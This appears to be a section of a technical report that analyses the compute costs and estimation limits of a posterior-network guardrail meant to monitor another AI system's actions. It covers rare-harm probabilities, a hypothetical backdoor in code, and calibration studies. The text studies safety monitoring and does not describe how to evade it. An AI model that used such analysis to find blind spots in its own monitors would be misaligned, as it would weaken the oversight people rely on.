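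Looking up information can improve an answer more than further reasoning can. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked which of four confidence levels the scientists had assigned to each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7 percent right by reasoning alone and 89.3 percent with web search. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the statements come word for word from public reports, so a search can find the label itself. Still, the experiment shows why the effects of reasoning and search have to be separated, since a model that searches more at high effort also has more evidence.

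### What averaging can and cannot repair

The Explainer's averaging belongs to the first use, reducing approximation error. How much it helps depends on what kind of error the network makes. Suppose the true posterior is 0.30, and single estimates, each based on one sampled set of latent statements, average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The random error of an average of *n* independent estimates is 0.20 / √*n*. The bias of 0.10 doesn't depend on *n*. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

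| Samples | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from the first few samples. Going from 25 samples to 10,000 takes 400 times the compute and hardly changes the error, but it makes the result look much more trustworthy than it is. After 100 samples, the usual 95 percent interval runs from 0.36 to 0.44 and excludes the true value.

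In the garden example, bias could come from a single bad judgment. If the Predictor estimates that the sprinkler ran on 50 percent of wet mornings, when the right figure is 68 percent, its average for rain is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1, or 60 percent instead of 45. Taking more samples doesn't correct this error.

Combining several forecasts from a language model can make them more accurate but still leave a systematic error. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025) report found that a simple average of independent forecasts did far better than a single forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which splits errors into bias, noise and lack of information, found that the median of five forecasts was generally better than one on 965 questions. But averaging left a systematic error in the AIA system's forecasts, since they improved again when its developers applied Platt scaling, a formula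 that stretches or shrinks forecasts by multiplying their log-odds. This brought the system level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

The same correction doesn't suit every system. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of averaged forecasts by √3, which turns 80 percent into 92 percent and 30 percent into 19 percent. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database. Correcting a bias requires past questions of the same kind with known answers, which nobody has for many of the latent statements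 that matter to a Scientist AI.

### Rare harms

A guardrail deals mostly with small probabilities, which are hard to estimate by sampling. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, and a system estimates this by sampling scenarios at random and counting those that end in harm. A set of 10,000 samples will include one harmful outcome on average, and none 37 percent of the time. With *n* samples, the estimate of a small probability *p* has a relative error of about 1 / √(*np*). Estimating *p* to within about 10 percent therefore takes about 100/*p* samples, or a million in this example.

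Relative error is what matters here, because the guardrail designed by Bengio and colleagues withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with staying silent, raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 10,000 multiplies the odds by a hundred. An error of 0.02, which was harmless in an estimate of 0.30, would hide that difference.

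In principle, amortized inference helps most with very small probabilities, because a network can output 0.0001 in one pass without counting outcomes. But the network has to learn that number first. If training draws its examples at random and harm has probability *p*, only about one example in 1/*p* will be harmful, so the network will need many examples unless it can generalise from more common situations.

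The Explainer's averaging falls between counting and a direct answer, because each sample gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If the risk is about 0.0001 in every scenario, a few samples are enough. But suppose nearly all of the risk comes from one unlikely statement, "the code contains a backdoor", which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true and would make harm 90 percent likely. Sampling truth values would then take about 10,000 samples, on average, to include one in which the statement is true. It is better to ask for the probability of harm with and without a backdoor and weight the two answers, which gives 0.0001 × 0.9 plus 0.9999 times the small risk without a backdoor. This takes only three judgments, but it works only if the Explainer thinks of the backdoor.

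Current models are poor at estimating small probabilities. Lee and colleagues also used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, in which disasters strike at random. They asked 940 questions about events with a true probability of at most 5 percent. The average true probability was 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. Stronger models overestimated less.

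Part of this error is unavoidable. The true probabilities depend on the full state of the simulated city, but the models received only a written summary. The researchers picked questions whose true probability was low, and the summary wouldn't always reveal that the event was so unlikely, so even a perfect forecaster working from it would have overestimated on average. The experiment also ran into the sampling problem. With 1,000 replays per city, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would usually never occur, and the researchers had to leave out 826 questions whose events never occurred.

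### Experiments on reasoning and calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. A good posterior should be calibrated when its prior is sound, but calibration is a weaker requirement. In the garden example, someone who says "20 percent" about rain every night is calibrated but wrong on a wet morning, when the posterior is 45 percent. Calibration tests can therefore show that a system's probabilities are bad, but passing them doesn't show that the system has computed a posterior.

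The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. Each model answered and then stated how likely its answer was to be right. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, a Qwen model trained on R1's solutions had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the ordinary version, though both got about 72 percent of answers right. (The count of 33 may be slightly off, since the published figures for two of the six reasoning models are identical throughout, which suggests a copying error.)

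To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway and found that calibration improved steadily with the length of reasoning completed. Removing the passages in which the Qwen model considered alternatives or backtracked widened its gap from 4.2 to 16.1 points. But forcing models to continue after they had finished gave no reliable further improvement.

These models were judging their own answers, which is a narrower task than estimating facts about the world. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two quantities even within this task. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate whether it is likely to answer the question correctly, while afterwards it can estimate whether the answer it produced is right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having an answer to check.

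Comparing long and short chains of thought can also mislead. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found lower accuracy with longer chains, but models write more on harder questions, so the length need not be the cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had the worst calibration of five models on 300 prediction-market questions, with an average gap of 39.5 points. The instructions asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50 percent on 299 questions, but only 40 percent resolved "yes" and it answered 65 percent correctly, so it had almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no. On that reading it was overconfident by about 15 points, which is still poor.

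The experiments that change only the effort setting mostly find no benefit for factual estimates. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each model gave an estimate and a 95 percent interval, usually at low, medium and high effort. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. More effort made the intervals wider on average but didn't significantly increase how often they contained the true value.

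Better models did help. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the correct answer 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A few results complicate the comparison between effort levels. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71 percent at low effort to 39 percent at medium, and DeepSeek's model ran out of tokens on most questions at low effort, so its results there cover only a small and probably easier subset. Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence by using 30 percent of the questions, with known answers, to calculate how much to widen the intervals on the rest.

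*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports something similar for short factual questions. GPT-5's score stayed at about 52 percent when it used ten times as many reasoning tokens, though Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than 5 percent. Lacombe and colleagues found that larger thinking budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident about climate statements. A likely explanation for all these results is that a model can't deduce a smoking rate it never learned. Such questions require few reasoning steps, and further thinking mostly goes over the same recalled information.

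Forecasting real events gives more favourable results. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict 330 news events from the first three months of 2026 while news articles arrived day by day. GPT 5.5's accuracy and Brier score improved with each increase in effort up to "high", then levelled off. But at high effort it also used its tools far more often, so it gathered more evidence as well as reasoning more. The evidence mattered, since cutting off new articles lowered final accuracy at the highest effort setting from 24.8 to 17.9 percent. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions. An ordinary search agent did much worse at low effort, while one that had to break each question into set parts stayed fairly stable.

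Small samples make such results uncertain. If an event's true probability is 30 percent, a forecast of 30 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 40 percent has an expected score of 0.22. That gap is twice its standard error only after about 340 resolved questions. An error of ten percentage points on every question could easily go unnoticed in a set of 90.

### Why stock returns say little about calibration

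In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether language models pick stocks more profitably when they reason more. Three small models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google scored 100 American stocks on 241 days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-rated stocks, bet against the ten lowest and held each position for five days. The models saw price data, news with company names, or news without them, which made nine comparisons between low reasoning and none (or minimal reasoning, for Google's model). Within each comparison, only the effort setting changed.

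None of the nine showed a reliable gain after trading costs. The estimates ranged from a loss of 1.1 hundredths of a percent per day to a gain of 6.2, and every 95 percent interval included zero. In a smaller test that repeated each request three times, low reasoning reduced the daily return of DeepSeek's model by 9 hundredths of a percent on news without names, with an interval from 1.8 to 16.2.

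This is weak evidence about probabilities. The portfolio depends on which stocks rank first and last, so a model that halved all its scores would hold the same stocks and earn the same return. The models did state their confidence, but nobody scored it against outcomes. Above all, share prices move so much for other reasons that a real improvement would be hard to detect. Chen and Wang set 0.25 hundredths of a percent per day as the smallest gain worth having. Even in the most precise of their nine comparisons, the interval extended 4.3 hundredths in each direction, and narrowing it to 0.25 would take about 300 years of trading. The amount of reasoning also varied widely, and OpenAI's model used only about 90 reasoning tokens per request at its low setting, so its results provide almost no evidence about long reasoning.

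One cited study did look at calibration. Sitjar turned chain-of-thought reasoning on and off in a model that traded a fund tracking the American stock market, and found that reasoning improved neither trading nor calibration overall.

### Which results carry over

The evidence on how many steps a problem requires carries over best to probabilities. If a conclusion depends on fifty deductions, a network that can't work through them in one pass can't reliably determine whether the conclusion is true, whether it outputs an answer or a probability. Unlike a chess program, a posterior network can report uncertainty. That makes its failures safer, but a guardrail that reports uncertainty on every difficult case will block a lot of harmless work.

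The results on coverage, voting and best-of-*n* mostly don't apply to probabilities, because they measure how easily a system can find something good. The same is true of much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues observed a narrower range of solutions after reinforcement learning, which would be an error in a posterior network.

The evidence from Hex and chess applies in part to probabilities. It shows that training can replace a great deal of lookahead, but strong play requires only a good ranking of moves. A network could learn to rank moves well long before its probabilities were accurate enough for a guardrail, so it probably takes more training for a single pass to be enough for posteriors than for moves.

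On balance, the mismatch therefore weakens the evidence for the claim that queries can be answered with little compute more than it weakens the evidence against it. The favourable results come from games, where many errors in the probabilities do no harm, while the main unfavourable result, that some questions need many steps, applies to probabilities too. In the claim's favour, a quick answer can be as good as a slow one when the evidence leaves real uncertainty, because there may be nothing further to work out. The experiments on factual estimates fit this, but their quick answers were badly overconfident, and were improved by a better model, new information or correction against known answers.

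## What a query costs when training and use share one budget

Even when training replaces test-time compute at a good rate, extra training lowers total compute only if it saves more across all queries than it uses. A much longer training run might be justified for a network that will answer a trillion questions, but not for one that will answer ten. Given the rate and the number of queries, one can calculate which split between training and use needs the least total compute, then compare that total with the compute for an ordinary training run.

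### The cheapest split

Let *C* be train-time compute and *N* the number of queries over the system's lifetime. Suppose answering a query at a fixed quality takes *k* × *C*^(−*a*) of test-time compute. The constant *k* is larger for harder questions, and *a* is the exchange rate between train-time and test-time compute on a logarithmic scale. If *a* is 1, ten times the train-time compute cuts the compute per query to a tenth. If *a* is 0.5, the compute per query falls only to about a third.

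This assumes that the tradeoff is a straight line on logarithmic scales, as Jones found in Hex. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a similar power law between model size and inference budget for one method of solving math problems.

The total to minimize is

*C* + *N* *k* *C*^(−*a*)

Extra training is worthwhile as long as it saves more on queries than it uses. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *C* is zero:

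1 − *a* *N* *k* *C*^(−*a*−1) = 0

Multiplying by *C* and rearranging gives

*N* *k* *C*^(−*a*) = *C* / *a*

The left side is the total compute used for queries over the model's lifetime. At the split that minimizes combined training and query compute, it equals the training compute *C* divided by *a*. This ratio is the same for any number of queries *N*, but both amounts depend on *N*, because solving for *C* gives (*aNk*)^(1/(1+*a*)). Each query then uses *C*/(*aN*), which falls as *N*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)).

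In Hex, training with 10 times the compute cut the search compute needed by a factor of 15, so the exponent *a* is about 1.18. At the optimum, all queries together use 0.85 times as much compute as training. If the number of queries grows 1,000-fold, the optimal training compute grows 24-fold and the compute per query falls by a factor of about 42. With *a* = 0.5, which is close to Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, queries use twice as much compute as training. The same growth in queries then raises the optimal training compute 100-fold and reduces the compute per query only by a factor of 10.

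In the example from the beginning, an ordinary training run takes as much compute as a trillion forward passes, and users ask a hundred billion questions that take 500 passes each. The table shows what this means for the total-cost claim by comparing that split with the best split at each rate. All rows except the second are in trillions of passes.

| | Ordinary training run | Best split, *a* = 1.18 | Best split, *a* = 0.5 |
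|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Passes per question | 500 | 55 | 171 |
| All questions | 50 | 5.5 | 17 |
| Total | 51 | 12 | 26 |

More training saves between half and three quarters of the compute, but the total still equals 12 or 26 ordinary training runs, so the claim about total compute is false here at either rate. A billion queries instead of a hundred billion would add only half a training run, even without extra training. Whether the claim holds therefore depends at least as much on how often people use the system as on how well amortization works.

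### How developers divide their compute

The research group Epoch AI has studied the same problem for several years. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far five techniques let developers trade training compute for test-time compute. They could not quantify this for chain of thought, because at the time a model either used it or didn't. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the largest ranges they found, with separate entries for repeated sampling depending on whether answers are easy or hard to check. The last column gives the average exchange rate these ranges imply.

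| Technique | Range in training | Range in test-time compute | Average *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller network on more data | 16 times | 5 times | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 40 times | 40 times | 1 |
| Removing weights from a trained network | about 10 times | about 10 times | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 2 |

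At these rates, the best query bill is between half the training bill and 1.7 times it.

Epoch AI derives the same optimum and illustrates it with a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for queries. If *a* is 1, using ten times as much compute for training cuts query compute to a tenth, so each takes 10 units and the total falls from 101 to 20. Epoch AI concludes that training and use should take similar amounts of compute. The two would differ by more than a factor of ten only if *a* were below 0.1 or above 10, and none of the measured rates is near either value.

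That conclusion is easy to confuse with the claim about total compute. In the laboratory's case, training and use take equal amounts of compute, but together they take twenty times as much as the original training run.

Actual compute allocation roughly fits the prediction. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, after giving research a larger share in 2024. But research includes many experiments besides the final training of released models, and Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that final training runs take only a small fraction of research compute. The estimate for the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, is about 12 percent, close to the share for OpenAI. If final runs take a tenth of research compute and research takes half of the total,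 then serving users takes ten times as much compute as the final runs, and the total is twenty times as much.

Developers also have to choose the length of training before they know how many queries will come. Epoch AI lists this among its simplifications. At the Hex rate, though, a developer who expects ten times too many or too few queries uses only 70 to 80 percent more compute than necessary.

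### Where the formula fails

A query takes at least one forward pass. In the example above, with a network of constant size and the Hex rate, about 200 times the ordinary training would bring 500 passes down to one. That much training becomes worthwhile at about 170 trillion questions. Beyond this point, more training saves nothing, and the compute used on queries grows with the number of questions. At ten quadrillion questions, it would be fifty times the training compute, even at one pass per answer. Epoch AI later made the same point, in an analysis of AI and economic growth, about any product that needs some minimum of compute, and added that the tradeoff usually holds over only a few factors of ten.

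The minimum compute per query rises when developers use larger networks. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson put the compute for one pass at about the square root of the compute for training. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and takes 3 × 10^11 per pass, so a trillion passes use as much compute as its training. By the same rule, a network trained with a hundred times the compute needs ten times as much for each pass. Once one pass is enough for a query, training a larger network with more compute makes answers more accurate but also increases the compute per query.

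Exchange rates measured in tokens also shrink when converted to compute, because larger networks use more compute per token. Ruiloba Portilla's figures for science questions imply that ten times the training compute cut the tokens needed by a factor of 14. If the network became √10 times larger, each token took 3.2 times as much compute, so the compute per query fell only by a factor of 4.4. That gives an *a* of about 0.65 and makes the total compute for queries about one and a half times the training compute.

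Developers can avoid some of this by training a small network for longer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how much longer. For a network with *P* parameters that trains on *D* tokens and draws *s* samples per question, they fitted the formula

loss = *E* + *A*/*P*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *G*/*s*^*γ*

where *E* is the error that remains however large the other quantities are. Training takes about 6*PD* operations, and the samples take about 2*Ps* for each token of output. With a fixed test-time budget, a network a tenth the size can therefore draw ten times as many samples.

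Chinchilla scaling, the usual rule for training alone, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues found that the best ratio was far higher when the budget also covered sampling. In one comparison with equal budgets, a network with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, solved 57.9 percent of a set of simple reasoning questions using 27 samples per question. A network with 901 million parameters solved 18.4 percent using about one sample per question.

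These scores measure coverage, which a posterior network can't easily use. All the networks had fewer than a billion parameters. The finding still held after further training on three of the tasks, though the small networks' advantage shrank somewhat.

The formula also assumes that training compute trades against test-time compute at the same rate for every question. Suppose 5 percent of the hundred billion questions each need another 5,000 written steps, however much the model is trained. These extra steps don't depend on *C*, so they disappear from the derivative and leave the best training run unchanged. But they add 25 trillion passes. At the Hex rate, total compute rises from the equivalent of 12 ordinary training runs to 37, and two thirds of it goes to steps that training can't remove.

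Training can also make extra test-time computation more productive instead of replacing it. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, solved a simple model of this in which questions vary in difficulty, the system makes *s* attempts at each one, and a perfect verifier recognises success. The share of unsolved questions falls as *s*^(−*b*). The exponent *b* starts low and rises with training until it reaches a limit set by how many very hard questions there are. Making ten times as many attempts cuts failures in half if *b* is 0.3 and to a tenth if *b* is 1.

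In Levi's model, it is best to train until *b* is close to its limit and then use further compute for attempts. The model includes the number of attempts at each question but not the number of questions people will ask, so it doesn't determine how to divide a lifetime budget between training and use. It does suggest that long deliberation by a poorly trained network is often a waste.

### Measured break-even points

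The formula describes an ideal developer who can choose any amount of training. Someone deciding whether to train a particular network needs only the break-even number of queries, which is the training compute divided by the compute saved per query.

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) trains a network to adjust an image generator for each prompt so that its pictures better match people's preferences, instead of optimizing every picture separately. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, training and producing pictures for 1,000 prompts took 8.83 GPU hours, of which training took 8. FreeDoM, a method that does all its work at test time, took 66 hours for the same number of prompts. HyperAlign therefore saved about 0.065 hours per prompt and made up its training time after about 123 prompts.

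The paper's speed table lists FreeDoM at 120 seconds per picture, about half the time its 66 hours imply. The 120-second figure would move the break-even point to about 250 prompts. The training method affects the break-even point more. DanceGRPO, which trains the image generator itself by reinforcement learning, took 216 hours and would need about 3,300 prompts to break even against FreeDoM's 66 hours.

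Posterior networks for small statistical problems can make up for their training time sooner. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) compares two ways of using a network already trained on many tables of data. Applying that network afresh to ten observations took 253 to 396 seconds. Training a small additional network took 27 to 73 seconds, after which each query took almost no time, so the additional network made up for its training time within three observations. These times exclude training the original network.

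The saving can also be much smaller. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a network that learns to show which parts of an image determined a classifier's decision. The table lists its break-even points with the others. The figure for human decisions follows from the times Li and colleagues reported.

| What the network does | Alternative | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors, starting from an existing network | applying that network afresh | 1 to 3 |
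| Posteriors for human decisions, with slow checks | MCMC on every dataset | about 116 |
| Adjusting an image generator | optimizing every picture | 123 to 250 |
| Explaining image classifications | slowest method tested | 1,190 |
| Explaining image classifications | fastest method tested | 19,190 |
| The same, with three refinement steps per query | fastest method tested | 51,760 |

The last two rows show how refinement reduces the network's savings. The network saved about 0.84 seconds per image compared with the fastest alternative, but three refinement steps used up about 0.53 seconds of that. A Scientist AI that often has to deliberate would lose part of its advantage in the same way.

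All these counts are tiny compared with the number of queries a widely used AI system receives. But each network handles one narrow kind of question, and its training took seconds or hours. Amortization can save more compute than training used after relatively few queries, but we can't tell from these examples how much training a network would need to give accurate posteriors about the world in general.

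### Search that moves into training

A network can answer in one pass partly because its training included long searches. Jones's agents searched 64 positions for every move of self-play, including agents that could later play well without looking ahead. Most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute also went into search.

Bengio's design has a similar compute overhead, because the Explainer also runs during training. Ordinary training on one token takes about as much compute as three forward passes. If one training example in a hundred also used 300 passes for proposals and judgments, the average would rise from three passes to six, doubling the compute for training. If every example did, training would take about a hundred times as much. Bengio and colleagues give no estimate, so either figure is possible.

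If each unit of useful training takes *m* times as much compute, the total compute to minimize is *mC* + *NkC*^(−*a*). At the minimum, query compute still equals training compute divided by *a*, so the ratio between them doesn't show how large the total is. The smallest possible total rises by a factor of *m*^(*a*/(1+*a*)). With *m* = 100, that factor is 12 at the Hex rate and 4.6 with *a* = 0.5. The total rises by less than a factor of 100 because the developer would train less and use more compute on each query.

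Developers may be able to reduce this expense. In *Learn to Rank*, training tests each explanation by altering the image in 16 steps. Using eight steps cut training from 4.5 hours to about 2, with a small loss of quality. Falling prices also make it cheaper to generate training data from long computations. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the conditions for training new models on such data are in place, although public figures don't show how much of this data laboratories use.

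### A guardrail that checks every action

A guardrail has to judge everything another AI system does, so it faces the largest possible number of queries. In early 2024, OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI compares this with a typical training run of 10 trillion tokens. Each training token takes about as much compute as three tokens in use, so the training run took as much compute as using the model for about 30 trillion tokens.

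Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, although a network can read many at once. A guardrail of the same size that read all this output once and judged it without writing anything would use 1.2 training runs' worth of compute each year. If each action in the output were 1,000 tokens long and the guardrail wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning about it, the guardrail would use 13 training runs' worth each year. The total-cost claim fails in the second case and is doubtful in the first, even though the first fully satisfies the cheap-query claim.

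A network a tenth the size would reduce the compute needed for reading to 0.12 training runs, but it might miss the rare cases that matter most for a guardrail. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that below a certain size, networks can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity.

The guardrail could also reason at length only about suspicious actions. Writing 10,000 tokens about one action in a hundred would add only 10 percent to the compute used for reading. The saving depends on the quick judgment picking out the right actions, and the confidence of current networks is a poor guide to which of their answers need checking.

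Delay is another reason to train for longer. At 100 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds, so an agent that takes 500 actions one after another would wait almost 14 hours for approvals. Training happens before anyone is waiting. If a developer weights a unit of test-time compute ten times as heavily as a unit of training compute because of the delay, the formula gives the same result as it would for ten times as many queries. At the Hex rate, the best training run becomes 2.9 times larger and each query uses 3.5 times less compute.

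In some applications, a slow answer has little value. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) gives the example of gravitational waves from two merging black holes. Computing the posterior in real time would let astronomers set up other instruments to catch further signals from the same event.

### A rare scientific question

A researcher might ask a system to judge only a hundred difficult hypotheses a year. If the system wrote a billion tokens about each, it would use 100 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of the training run in Epoch AI's example. The claim about total compute would still be true, but the claim that each query takes little compute would be wrong by a factor of a billion. Training a special network for these questions would make sense only if many similar ones were likely to follow.

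A billion tokens might not improve the answer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that combining several techniques could have the same effect as using 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute, and that the tradeoff can extend much further when a system can check its answers with little compute, as it can with a formal proof. Most hypotheses about the world can't be checked this way, and more samples won't remove a consistent bias.

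Long deliberation is therefore easiest to fit within the compute budget for unusual questions, where a network's immediate answer is also least reliable. Researchers can take advantage of this because they usually know when their question is unusual, but a guardrail must first use the quick check to find the unusual action among billions of ordinary ones.
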